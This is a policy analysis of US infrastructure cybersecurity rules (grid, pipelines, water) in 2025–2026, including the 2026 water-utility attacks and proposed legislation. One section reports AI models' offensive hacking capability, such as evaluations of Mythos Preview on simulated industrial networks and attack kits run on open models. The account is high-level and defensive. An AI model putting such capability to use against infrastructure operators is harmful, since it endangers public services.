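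Atkins and Lawson (2021), in *An Improvised Patchwork*, come closest to comparing infrastructure sectors directly. They interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers about partnerships between government and industry. The partnerships' success varied considerably, and the main predictors seemed to be the threat cyberattacks posed to a company's own operations and pressure from regulators. The partnerships tended to work better with some regulation behind them, although officials had presented them as an alternative to it. The study relies on the judgment of people who took part in the policy, so it is better evidence of how companies respond to pressure than of how secure they are.

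### Why the numbers mislead

Comparing the number of attacks in regulated and unregulated sectors would show very little about whether mandates work. Companies leave many incidents unreported, and a sector with no duty to report, such as water, can look safer than one with a strict duty. FERC's auditors have found that even some companies with a duty to report potential compromises did not do so, according to GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs*. Rules can also raise the count while improving security, because a company that must monitor its network will discover intruders it would once have missed.

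Regulated companies also differ from unregulated ones in ways that mandates don't explain. The CIP standards are strictest for the largest control centres, and the TSA's directives apply to about 100 of the most important pipeline systems. Such companies would have bigger security teams than a rural water district even without a mandate, which can make mandates look more effective than they are. They also attract more capable attackers, which has the opposite effect.

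A year without a serious attack is weak evidence that a mandate works. Suppose that 100 utilities each face a 1 percent chance per year of an attack that cuts off their service. The chance that none of them suffers one in a given year is about 37 percent. If a new rule halves the risk, that chance rises to about 61 percent. A quiet year is thus only about 1.7 times as likely if the rule works this well as if it does nothing. It would take about six quiet years in a row to raise that ratio to 20, and only if attackers did not become more numerous or skilled over that time. That assumption is unrealistic given how fast AI is improving.

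### Minimum standards and paperwork

The case for minimum standards therefore rests more on how attacks happen than on statistics. Colonial Pipeline, Change Healthcare and many of the water controllers that Iranian hackers reached in 2023 lacked a basic precaution, such as a second proof of identity or a changed default password. A short list of required measures would have covered these gaps, and an inspector could have checked each one in a few minutes. FERC's audits suggest that companies mostly carry out specific requirements when someone checks. Such rules would probably stop many easy attacks, but there is much less reason to think they would stop a patient foreign intelligence service.

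Requiring documents achieves far less on its own. The water law asked only for an assessment and a plan, and many of the utilities the EPA inspected had not met even that requirement. FERC's staff tell companies in their audit reports that having a policy is not enough unless employees apply it consistently. Documents are still useful to an inspector who reads them, since a company can hardly protect a controller that is missing from its own inventory.

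The EPA could find out at little expense whether the 2018 law has improved security. The law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their security, and systems just below that threshold are otherwise much like those just above it. If the agency scanned both groups, any large difference in exposed equipment would probably be due to the law. The inspector general's scan could not show this because the smallest system in it served about fifteen times as many people as the threshold.

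## How AI changes the speed of attacks, 2025 to 2026

Most American security rules for infrastructure were written when attackers needed weeks or months to prepare. This is partly why a power company can take weeks to deal with a software fix and a state can leave years between inspections of a waterworks. By late 2026, AI had cut some of that preparation to hours, although most of the weaknesses attackers used were old.

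### What AI speeds up

An intruder first needs to find a weakness, such as an error in a program's code or a login page that a company has forgotten. AI models can search a large program, or all of a company's internet addresses, far faster than a person can. Software makers also use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own code.

The intruder then has to turn the weakness into a working attack. When a software maker releases a fix, it usually describes the flaw, so attackers learn about it on the same day as customers. Writing attack code from that description often took a specialist days or weeks, which gave customers time to install the fix, but AI can now write much of the code.

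Industrial equipment had some extra protection because few hackers understood it. Attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals, Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios (Sabin, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, 2026). In August 2026, American officials warned that hackers were using an AI-written script against a device that is common in infrastructure and was also involved in that summer's attacks on water systems.

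AI also lets one group run many intrusions at once, which probably matters most for small operators. A criminal gang would rarely have spent a day on a water district with 4,000 customers, because there was little to steal. If an attempt takes almost no effort, the district becomes worth attacking.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make their attacks faster and more efficient.

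### What tests have measured

The most thorough public assessment concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release generally. In April 2026 the company began giving selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

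Most of these tests measure exploitation, in which a model has to write code that takes advantage of a weakness. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers had been most worried by the model's ability to combine small weaknesses into a complete attack. The gain matters a great deal to operators that install fixes slowly, because they run software with publicly known flaws.

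Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding unknown flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262 percent more. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so companies may simply have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

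*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, takes the opposite view and treats discovery as the model's biggest advance. Epoch AI's reading is more convincing because it accounts for the extra spending. The disagreement matters less to a waterworks than to a software company, because a waterworks is often still exposed to publicly known flaws.

Most of the tests in the index use websites, browsers and operating systems, so the scores are a poor guide to attacks on pumps and breakers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closer to testing such attacks with practice networks, called cyber ranges, on which a model must complete a whole chain of steps without help. One of these, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

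AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks on vulnerable networks that would take professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises. In the tests, AISI staff told the model to attack and gave it network access, and no defenders tried to stop it. Its success rate of three in ten attempts therefore can't be applied directly to a real power station, where an attacker could also try more than ten times.

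By December newer models had gone further. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh urged organisations to reconsider their risk. Two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, in which the designers had planted no flaws. The NCSC advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

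Anthropic can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Restricting the most capable models helps only until open-weight models are as capable. That may give operators some extra months, but a federal rule usually takes years.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

For much of 2026, evidence of harm lagged behind the test scores. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). This was still the case on 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

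Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) described attackers using kits that security firms had designed for testing a client's defences. The attackers ran the kits on cheap open models or on illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The kits worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without such tools, and they cost little to run. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that security companies were also tracking an increase.

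On 5 December, the FBI also warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. A presidential order now requires the federal government to call AI "super intelligence", according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations.

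These warnings are better evidence that the attacks are happening than of how common they are. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a security news site's summary, reports that the FBI gave no count and named no victims, and that people still chose the targets and supervised the tools. The site also says such tools are hard to withdraw. The code-sharing site GitHub took down one popular kit on 8 October, but of the 8,427 control panels for it that researchers found online between June and late November, 7,596 first appeared after that date. Some of these belong to legitimate testers.

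The NCSC wrote that attackers were exploiting no "new or novel" weaknesses, and that the kits gave them no tools they couldn't already obtain. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the centre also thought that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The kits try so many things so quickly that a company that watches its network can spot them easily.

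Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director of the FBI's cyber division, said that attackers were still exploiting basic lapses and that precautions such as multi-factor authentication would greatly reduce the risk (Starks, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, 2026). When advanced models from four large companies broke into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

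The sceptics are probably right about the attacks so far, but investigators can only describe the attacks they detect. An AI tool that worked slowly and quietly might not appear in their figures, and the NCSC warned that future kits could be stealthier. Even if ordinary precautions would stop nearly all of these attacks, American regulators still need operators to take them, and no federal rule requires this of most water systems.

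### From published flaw to attack

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw after its publication in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. By April 2026 the average was 12 hours, according to Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk*. The article attributes the drop to Mythos, which is unlikely because only selected organisations had the model that month. *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, argues more convincingly that the time had been falling sharply for years.

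Such averages cover only the flaws that attackers used, and attackers never use most published flaws. Twelve hours is a reasonable planning figure for a serious flaw in popular internet-facing software. It would be far too short for a typical flaw in an obscure pump controller, at least until AI makes obscure equipment as easy to attack as popular software.

Colleen Ferranti, another FBI official, told a conference in September 2026 that organisations could no longer rely on installing fixes once a quarter and should install them continuously, starting with the greatest risks. This is harder in a plant that has to stop production to restart a controller. The number of fixes is also rising. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had already told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates.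 Horne said that the developers of Linux, an operating system inside much industrial equipment, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

### The grid's 35-day steps

The grid is the only infrastructure sector in which a long-standing federal standard sets fixed periods for dealing with patches. Under CIP-007, a company with high- or medium-grade systems works through these steps:

1. At least once every 35 days, it checks for newly released security patches and decides which ones apply to its equipment.
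2. Within 35 days of finishing that check, it installs each patch that applies, or writes a dated plan to reduce the risk in another way.
3. It carries out the plan by the date it chose, unless a senior manager approves an extension.

If a patch comes out just after a check, the company can take 35 days to evaluate it and another 35 to act, or 70 days in all. If attackers need 12 hours to exploit the flaw, the company can comply with the standard and still be exposed for 69.5 days, or longer if it chooses a plan instead of installing the patch.

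The 35-day periods are easier to justify for a control room than for a website. The computers they cover usually sit behind barriers, and a faulty patch could itself cause a power cut. The periods are also maximums, so a company can act on the first day. But as AI multiplies the number of patches, the paperwork will grow, and engineers will have less time to pick out the few that matter.

### Eight years to monitor a network

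Another grid standard shows how long a sensible idea can take to become mandatory. The CIP standards had concentrated on keeping intruders out of a company's protected network, but the SolarWinds spies got in through a trusted software update. In January 2023, FERC directed NERC in Order No. 887 to write a standard for monitoring traffic inside the network, so that a company could notice an intruder who had already got in.

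NERC filed the standard, CIP-015-1, in June 2024, and FERC approved it a year later. FERC also wanted monitoring to cover the systems that control electronic and physical access. NERC added these in CIP-015-2, which FERC approved on 10 August 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026) points out that the approval did not change any deadlines, because NERC had tied the new version to the old one's timetable.

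| Compliance date | What companies must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | Networks of all high-grade systems, and of medium-grade systems in control centres that have outside connections |
| 1 October 2029 | Access-control systems at those control centres |
| 1 October 2030 | Networks of the remaining medium-grade systems with outside connections, such as those in substations |
| 1 October 2031 | Access-control systems at those other sites |

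The first compliance date is 68 months after FERC's order. Drafting and voting took 17 of those months, FERC's review took 12, and companies have the other 39 to prepare. Some of that preparation time is unavoidable, since companies have to buy sensors, install them without interrupting supply, and learn what normal traffic looks like. It is less clear why a major control centre should need more than three years. Monitoring would be especially useful now, because the kits attackers use are at their easiest to detect.

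### The timescales compared

The table compares how long an attack takes with how long several rules have taken. Each duration is the end date minus the start date, with 5 December 2026 as the end date for unfinished rules.

| Event | Start | End | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit a published flaw | Publication | First use, on average | 12 hours |
| TSA issues its first pipeline order | 7 May 2021, Colonial attack | 27 May 2021 | 20 days |
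| Grid company handles a patch under CIP-007 | Day 0, patch released | Day 70, last day to install it or write a plan | 70 days |
| Data-centre standards pass NERC's final ballot | 16 July 2026, FERC's order | By 15 October 2026 | 91 days |
| State inspects a water system again | Year 0, last survey | Year 3 to 5, next survey | 3 to 5 years |
| TSA writes a permanent pipeline rule | 30 November 2022, advance notice | Unfinished | 4 years so far |
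| CISA writes the CIRCIA reporting rule | 15 March 2022, act signed | Unfinished | 4 years 8 months so far |
| Grid control centres start internal monitoring | 19 January 2023, FERC's order | 1 October 2028 | 5 years 8 months |
| The last grid sites finish | 19 January 2023, FERC's order | 1 October 2031 | 8 years 8 months |

Comparing the 12 hours attackers need for each flaw with the time it takes to write a rule makes regulators look worse than they are, because they don't need a new rule for each flaw. A ban on default passwords that took five years to write would still stop a five-minute attack. Slow rulemaking does the most damage when a rule has to keep up with attackers' methods or when no rule is in force, as with water.

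### A faster standard

The data-centre row shows that the grid's process can move quickly. Large data centres can destabilise the grid. If the voltage dips, thousands of servers may switch to backup power at once, suddenly leaving the grid with far more electricity than it needs. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared this way after a power line fault, according to a NERC review.

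On 16 July, FERC's order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to submit standards for connecting large computing sites safely. The standards had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October, Walton reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). They would apply to computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. They concern the grid's stability and would not require data centres to defend themselves against hackers.

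NERC's standards committee authorized the work on 18 March, four months before FERC's order. Even counting from that date, NERC reached the final ballot in only about seven months, compared with 17 months to draft CIP-015-1. It limited the first standards to what it called essential actions and left the rest for 2027. The engineers also worked from recorded disturbances rather than a hypothetical danger.

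The energy secretary had pressed FERC in October 2025 to speed up connections for large customers, and NERC had asked for prompt action. FERC then set a binding date because it wanted more certainty than "voluntary timelines" would give. Power companies may also have found it easier to vote for rules that place much of the burden on data-centre owners. Few of these conditions apply to a security standard, which usually makes the voters spend money on their own equipment to prevent an attack most have never had.

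After the ballot, the standards still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC, and companies will then need time to comply. Judging by CIP-015, compliance could take the longest. But the power FERC used in July also covers cybersecurity, and FERC had set a short deadline before, giving NERC 90 days in 2014 to write the physical security standard. It could do the same for a security standard against AI-enabled attacks if that standard were equally narrow.

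### Rules that age

Rules that name a technique or set a fixed interval become outdated fastest. The TSA's detailed 2021 measures against ransomware lasted a year. A 35-day review made sense when attackers took two months to exploit a new flaw. Periodic tests become outdated too, and the FBI now warns that traditional penetration tests measure resilience only against attackers who work at human speed. The TSA's "timely manner" and the Coast Guard's "without delay" should last longer because regulators can read them more strictly as attacks get faster, although companies may fairly complain that they can't tell in advance what counts as late.

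Other precautions work however fast an attack is. A factory password is useless to an intruder once the owner has changed it, and speed does not help an attacker reach a pump controller that has no internet connection. In *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, New Zealand's cyber security centre recommends putting as few systems as possible online, especially operational technology. If an attack gets through, staff who can run the plant by hand can limit the damage, as they did at Aliquippa.

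These precautions still need upkeep. A firewall between the office network and the pump controls is software with flaws, and a contractor may add a connection for remote maintenance and forget to remove it. Few operators could run a large regional grid by hand for long, and a small waterworks can run by hand only if someone still remembers how. An inspector therefore has to check that the separation exists and watch the staff work the valves by hand, since a certificate could be wrong about both.

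Faster defence can also conflict with safe operation. The FBI recommends that systems automatically revoke stolen passwords and isolate infected machines, with people reviewing the decision afterwards. That is good advice for an office, but in a control room an automatic lockout at the wrong moment could leave an operator unable to close a valve. Pipeline companies had the same problem with the TSA's first protection order. Separate networks and manual controls avoid it because they don't require software to decide within seconds whether an operator is an intruder.

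Some sectors already require a few of these lasting precautions. The TSA makes critical pipelines separate their office and control networks, and the Coast Guard bans default passwords on new port equipment, with exceptions. Water utilities have no federal duty to do any of this, though many could operate by hand and easily change a password.

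## The 2026 attacks on water systems and the government's response

In late July 2026, hackers began taking over controllers at water utilities across the United States through security gaps that no federal rule required the utilities to close. The attacks revived a debate that had stalled in 2023 over whether Congress should set security standards for water utilities or only pay for help.

### What the attackers did

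Hackers disabled the computers that run the well and treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a town of under 2,000 residents, and officials asked people to save water until staff restored the system some hours later, Willson reported. AP's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated* (2026) reported that more than 30 systems in the state were targeted. One was in Plymouth, a suburb of about 80,000 people. On 1 August, Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of them still operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

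In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) reported that the attackers looked for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. They then changed the passwords to lock out the operators, or changed the controllers' network addresses to take them off the network. Some utilities had to run their plants by hand for long periods, and some told customers to boil their water.

Many of the controllers were connected to the internet through cellular modems. A contractor may install one on a remote pump so that an engineer can check it from a laptop. If the modem is exposed directly to the internet, a stranger can reach the pump too. CISA warned that even well-run utilities should check for modems that suppliers had installed without documenting them, because routine scans may miss them. The EPA inspector general's 2024 scan of large utilities could have missed them too.

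The harm to the public was small. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the boil-water notices were precautions, and nobody reported a major problem with the safety of drinking water. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA had seen no significant disruption by late August. But an attacker who can lock an operator out of a treatment controller may also be able to change what the controller does.

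### How many systems

The counts of attacked systems are hard to reconcile. On 10 August Willson reported attacks on at least 30 systems in 12 states, but Minnesota and Michigan alone had by then reported about 40. On 21 August CISA published the first federal count, which was more than 100 systems attacked in July.

Several headlines reported that figure as 100 utilities. CISA's statement, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, refers to "internet-exposed systems", and one utility may own several. The figure also counts targets rather than successful break-ins, and it leaves out August, when a water-sector security group described the attacks as "ongoing and expanding". It is the best count available, but it does not show how many utilities lost control of their equipment.

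Utilities have no federal duty to report a cyberattack, but a Minnesota law in effect since December 2024 requires public bodies to tell the state about a cyber incident within 72 hours. That may help explain why Minnesota reported so many attacks so early. Other states may have had as many attacks but learned of fewer.

### Iran and AI

Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, according to sources cited in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). Federal agencies had warned in April that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting industrial controllers in American infrastructure. They updated the warning on 22 July, days before the attacks in Minnesota, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The United States was at war with Iran that year.

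*Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) treated the campaign as Iranian and described it as "months in the making". *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still called the Iranian link suspected on 20 August. Iran is the most likely culprit because the targets and method closely resemble those of the 2023 attack on Aliquippa, but the method is simple enough for anyone to copy.

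There is no public proof that the July attackers used AI. The AI-written script that officials warned about in August does not show who wrote the tools used in July. An ordinary script can search the internet for exposed controllers and try a list of factory passwords, so the speed of the campaign is weak evidence for or against the use of AI.

Garcia said that the missing precautions were basic ones that experts had known about for decades. Dana Simberkoff of the software company AvePoint told SecureWorld that AI had made the problem more urgent but that "the vulnerabilities were already there". The campaign is therefore good evidence that many waterworks are poorly defended against AI-enabled attackers, but weak evidence of what those attackers can do.

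### Warnings without orders

The 2026 attacks were a fair test of voluntary security because water systems had been warned. About three months earlier, federal agencies named the likely attackers and the type of equipment they would target. In another bulletin before the attacks, the EPA "strongly encouraged" all water systems to reduce the exposure of their control equipment and replace default passwords. More than 100 systems were still exposed in July.

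Nobody knows how many utilities acted on the warnings, so the campaign does not prove that warnings are useless. But the utilities that ignored them were probably the ones with the least staff. In a small town, one person may run the waterworks and have other jobs. Disconnecting a modem requires no new equipment, but that person may then have to drive to the pump station to check on the station. CISA's recommended alternative, a guarded gateway, needs someone to install and maintain it.

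The EPA might have been able to use its emergency power, since an exposed treatment controller during a hacking campaign could well count as an imminent danger. But the agency would have had to know which utilities were exposed and issue orders one at a time. No water, pipeline or grid regulator appears to have issued a binding order in 2026 aimed specifically at AI-enabled attacks.

Existing law requires almost nothing of a town like Braham, which is too small to be covered by the 2018 assessment requirement or by the reporting requirement that CISA proposed under CIRCIA.

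### What the Water Cyber Shield Act would require

Democratic Senators Adam Schiff of California and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 7 August and announced it three days later. The bill has three titles, on drinking water, sewage and incident reports.

The bill's first title starts by strengthening the 2018 law. A utility serving more than 3,300 people would have to assess its cyber risks by an approved method and list in its emergency plan the countermeasures it intends to adopt, with a schedule. During a security assessment, the utility would give those parts of its documents to the regulator, which could reject them if they were incomplete or fell short of federal standards. The regulator could not demand the rest, such as the sections on fences or chemical storage. The bill would also repeal an option that lets utilities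 meet the 2018 duties by following recognized industry standards.

The bill then orders the EPA to write baseline security standards "by rulemaking". The agency would have to work with CISA and NIST, consult the states, and set up an advisory committee that includes water systems of various sizes. The standards must account for differences in utilities' capacity and risk, and the EPA could set separate standards for different groups.

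These standards would apply to any public water system that uses operational technology, regardless of how many people it serves, and would cover both that technology and the computers connected to it. Regulators would inspect a representative sample of systems each year and make violators correct their faults. Braham would come under federal security standards for the first time, though probably lighter ones than a big city's.

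The EPA would enforce these requirements unless a state applied to take over, and the agency would have 180 days to decide on an application. The state would have to show that its rules were at least as strict, that it could punish violations and keep documents secret, and that it had enough qualified staff. The EPA could later take the role back.

The second title creates similar duties for sewage plants, which federal cybersecurity law has mostly not covered. It applies to plants that serve more than 10,000 people and have a design flow of at least a million gallons, presumably per day, though the text gives no time unit.

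The third title amends CIRCIA. It would require community water systems serving more than 3,300 people, and the larger sewage plants, to report, so CISA could not leave them out when it narrows its rule. CISA would have to send copies of their reports to the EPA. The bill would also let CISA enforce the reporting requirement against utilities owned by state and local governments, which CIRCIA now exempts from enforcement. Braham would still be too small to have to report.

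### How the bill answers the 2023 lawsuit

The bill deals with nearly every objection that the states and water associations raised against the EPA's 2023 memorandum.

| Objection in 2023 | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| The EPA skipped notice and comment | It must write the standards through a rulemaking |
| Congress had left security to the utilities | Congress would amend the 2018 law and expressly order federal standards |
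| Small systems were meant to be exempt | The standards cover them, but the EPA may set lighter ones |
| Public records could reveal weaknesses | Security documents that utilities submit are exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws |
| States could lose funding and control of their drinking-water programmes | A state can leave security to the EPA without affecting its other powers |
| State inspectors lacked training | Only states with enough expert staff can take on the work |

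Even after *Loper Bright*, a court would then have little reason to question whether the EPA may regulate water systems' computers, but utilities could still challenge particular standards.

The bill exempts documents that a utility submits from disclosure, but does not expressly extend that exemption to what an inspector writes after visiting the plant. An inspector's note that a town's chlorine controller has no password would interest an attacker more than the town's own assessment.

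### Weak points in the bill

The bill sets no deadline for the baseline standards, on which nearly everything else depends, although it gives the EPA 180 days to write secrecy procedures, a year for the rules on state applications and two years to choose measures of progress. Agencies can miss deadlines, as CISA has done by more than a year with the CIRCIA rule, but without one an unwilling EPA could delay the standards for much longer.

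The bill also leaves open how many systems regulators must inspect. If a state visited 2 percent of its systems a year, each would be inspected once every 50 years on average. The sample must be representative, to give a fair picture of all systems, but also reflect risk, to send inspectors to the worst ones. A regulator could divide its inspections between these aims, but a small sample would serve neither well.

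The bill's measures of progress have a similar flaw. States would report to the EPA each year on how their systems were doing, but they would base those reports on reviews of utilities' own assessments, not on inspections. Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer do not have to write an assessment. The EPA could therefore end up reporting to Congress only on the quality of larger utilities' paperwork.

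The text that Schiff's office released also has drafting errors. The clause that gives inspectors a right of entry refers to a paragraph that does not exist, and the table of contents lists two sections that are missing. Committees routinely fix such mistakes, but if the faulty reference remained, it could help a utility keep an inspector out.

The *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, says the bill is "not an unfunded mandate". The bill authorizes $300 million a year for drinking water and the same for sewage from 2027 to 2032, or $3.6 billion in all. That is much more than Congress has offered before, but the drinking-water money, split evenly among the country's roughly 144,000 public water systems, comes to about $2,100 per system per year. That could pay for a secure gateway in some towns, but not for a security specialist.

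An authorization also only permits spending, and Congress never funded the grants in the 2018 law. The bill lets unspent authority roll over to later years, but it does not suspend the utilities' duties if Congress never provides the money.

### Money without mandates

Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican who chairs the Environment and Public Works Committee, called the attacks "frightening" but told Willson that the solution was more resources. She argued that utilities lacked the capacity to deal with hackers and "don't know what to ask for" because they had never had to. At a committee hearing on water security, she had also called for solutions that suit utilities of different sizes, according to her office.

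Capito has a point about capacity, since ordering a town to secure a controller does little good if nobody there knows how. But grants have the same problem, because a utility that does not know what to ask for is unlikely to write a good application. With a short list of required measures, it would at least know what to spend the money on. Capito's other point, about size, is compatible with Schiff's bill, which lets the EPA set different standards for different systems.

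Capito's approach has moved further through Congress. In July, before the attacks, her committee unanimously approved the Water Resources Development Act of 2026. WaterISAC's *Senate Committee Advances WRDA 2026 with New Cybersecurity Provisions for Water Systems* (2026) reported that the bill would add cybersecurity to several EPA infrastructure programmes for the first time, including $25 million a year for one that had covered only natural hazards. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also renew a grant programme for systems serving 10,000 people or more, let a programme for small and disadvantaged communities pay for security, fund training and create grants for wastewater systems. It sets no security standards for utilities.

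The Senate referred the Water Cyber Shield Act to the same committee. By early December there was no sign that Congress had passed either bill.

The existing programmes are a reason to be cautious about new ones. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress has provided no money specifically for a 2021 programme of advanced technology grants, as with the 2018 grants. Emergency money that utilities could in principle use after a cyberattack has gone to the water crisis in Jackson, Mississippi, and to hurricane damage. Congress did begin to fund the grant programme for larger systems in the 2023 fiscal year, but Braham would be too small to apply.

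Water associations want more money as well. AWWA asked Congress to consider renewing cybersecurity grants for state and local governments and expanding a programme in which travelling experts help rural systems. It also backs an industry-run body that would write standards under EPA supervision. Rep. Cisneros's office announced a bill to renew a grant programme for small systems, and its sponsors cited the attacks.

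### Free AI tools and free monitoring

Two pilot programmes would give operators access to advanced AI models. The Office of the National Cyber Director recently started one in Texas, where private companies offer security and AI services to water utilities. Starks (2026), in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, reported criticism that participation is voluntary for the companies and that the programme has no significant budget.

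Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the other, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 21 September with sponsors from both parties. It would have the Department of Homeland Security buy access to AI models and provide it free through CISA, with technical help, so that operators could find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would have priority. The bill authorizes $100 million from 2027 to 2031.

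That averages $20 million a year for all 16 infrastructure sectors. Even if all of it went to the country's roughly 49,500 community water systems, each would get about $400 a year. The programme would therefore have to pick a few participants or spend the money on a shared service.

An AI model could help a town with no security staff by reading firewall settings, explaining the manual for a 20-year-old controller or drafting instructions for closing an unneeded connection. Before the July attacks, a free scan or a walk round the pump stations could have found most of the exposed equipment without a powerful model, but too few people were available to secure it. A model with direct access to a control network could also become another way in for attackers, so a careful programme would give it copies of settings and leave the changes to staff.

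The Water Watch Center offers more hands-on help. The National Rural Water Association, which joined the 2023 lawsuit against the EPA's mandate, launched it in August with DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers. The centre pays security companies to advise rural utilities and monitor them for intruders, at no charge to the utilities. It was helping utilities in 26 states by 20 November, according to *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026).

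The number of states is a poor guide to how many of the tens of thousands of small systems have signed up. Still, the centre started work within weeks of the attacks, while the bills were in committee, and its founders know the towns they serve. Its main limit is that joining is voluntary, so a utility that ignored the federal warnings can ignore this offer too.

### Who would do the work

CISA would run Gottheimer's programme and help write Schiff's standards. The Trump administration has cut its funding significantly, and the agency's plan to hire about 250 people would restore only part of what it lost. CISA issued its alert within days of the Minnesota attacks, but took until 21 August to publish a guide to finding exposed equipment.

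The EPA has the same difficulty. It said in July 2025 that its workforce would fall to about 12,400, from about 16,200 in January. Under Schiff's bill, it would have to check water systems itself in every state that did not take over the work. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people doubt whether expertise in water extends to computers. If they are right, few states would qualify at first, and the EPA's smaller staff would have to do most of the inspections.

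The bill mainly funds utilities and sets aside no money for EPA inspectors. A mandate that relied on the EPA's current staff could easily run into the same problem the TSA had before 2021, when a handful of people oversaw the country's pipelines.

The 2015 act that protects companies when they share information about attacks also needs a lasting renewal, because Congress revived it only temporarily in November 2025. AWWA asked Congress to consider the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act, which would renew it for ten years. Without the act's legal protection, a utility's lawyers may advise it not to disclose an intrusion, and neighbouring towns would learn the attacker's method later.

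### State rules

A state legislature can regulate its own utilities under its general powers, without waiting for Congress. A state regulator acting under a clear state law therefore avoids the question of authority that ended the EPA's memorandum.

Since 2017, New Jersey has required water systems with more than 500 service connections to have a cybersecurity programme if their controls are connected to the internet. A 2021 law also required these programmes to follow a recognized standard, such as NIST's framework, and utilities to report incidents to the state. Five hundred connections serve roughly 1,300 people, so the rule would probably cover a town the size of Braham.

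In July 2025, New York proposed rules that would require community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their weaknesses, train staff and report incidents within 24 hours. Systems serving more than 50,000 would also have to monitor their networks. Maryland passed a law the same year that requires water and sewage systems to complete security assessments and report incidents.

New Jersey was among the states that reported attacks in the summer of 2026. Nobody has published whether the state's law covered the targets or how far the attackers got, so the attacks don't show that the law failed. Comparing exposed controllers in New Jersey with those in a similar state without such a law would be more informative, and CISA's scans could probably supply the data.

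State rules protect only residents of the states that pass them. People in Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa, which sued the EPA in 2023, are unlikely to get strict state rules soon. A hacker can also attack towns in 12 states in the same week, and a small state agency has little chance of seeing the whole campaign.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Schiff and Gottheimer will have to reintroduce their bills if Congress has not passed them by then. A spokesperson for Schiff told Willson in August that the senator might try to add his bill to a larger package before the end of the year. The water resources bill is the obvious candidate, because Congress usually passes one every two years and the 2018 one included the current assessment requirement. But the bill passed committee unanimously, and adding a mandate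 could lose it Republican votes.

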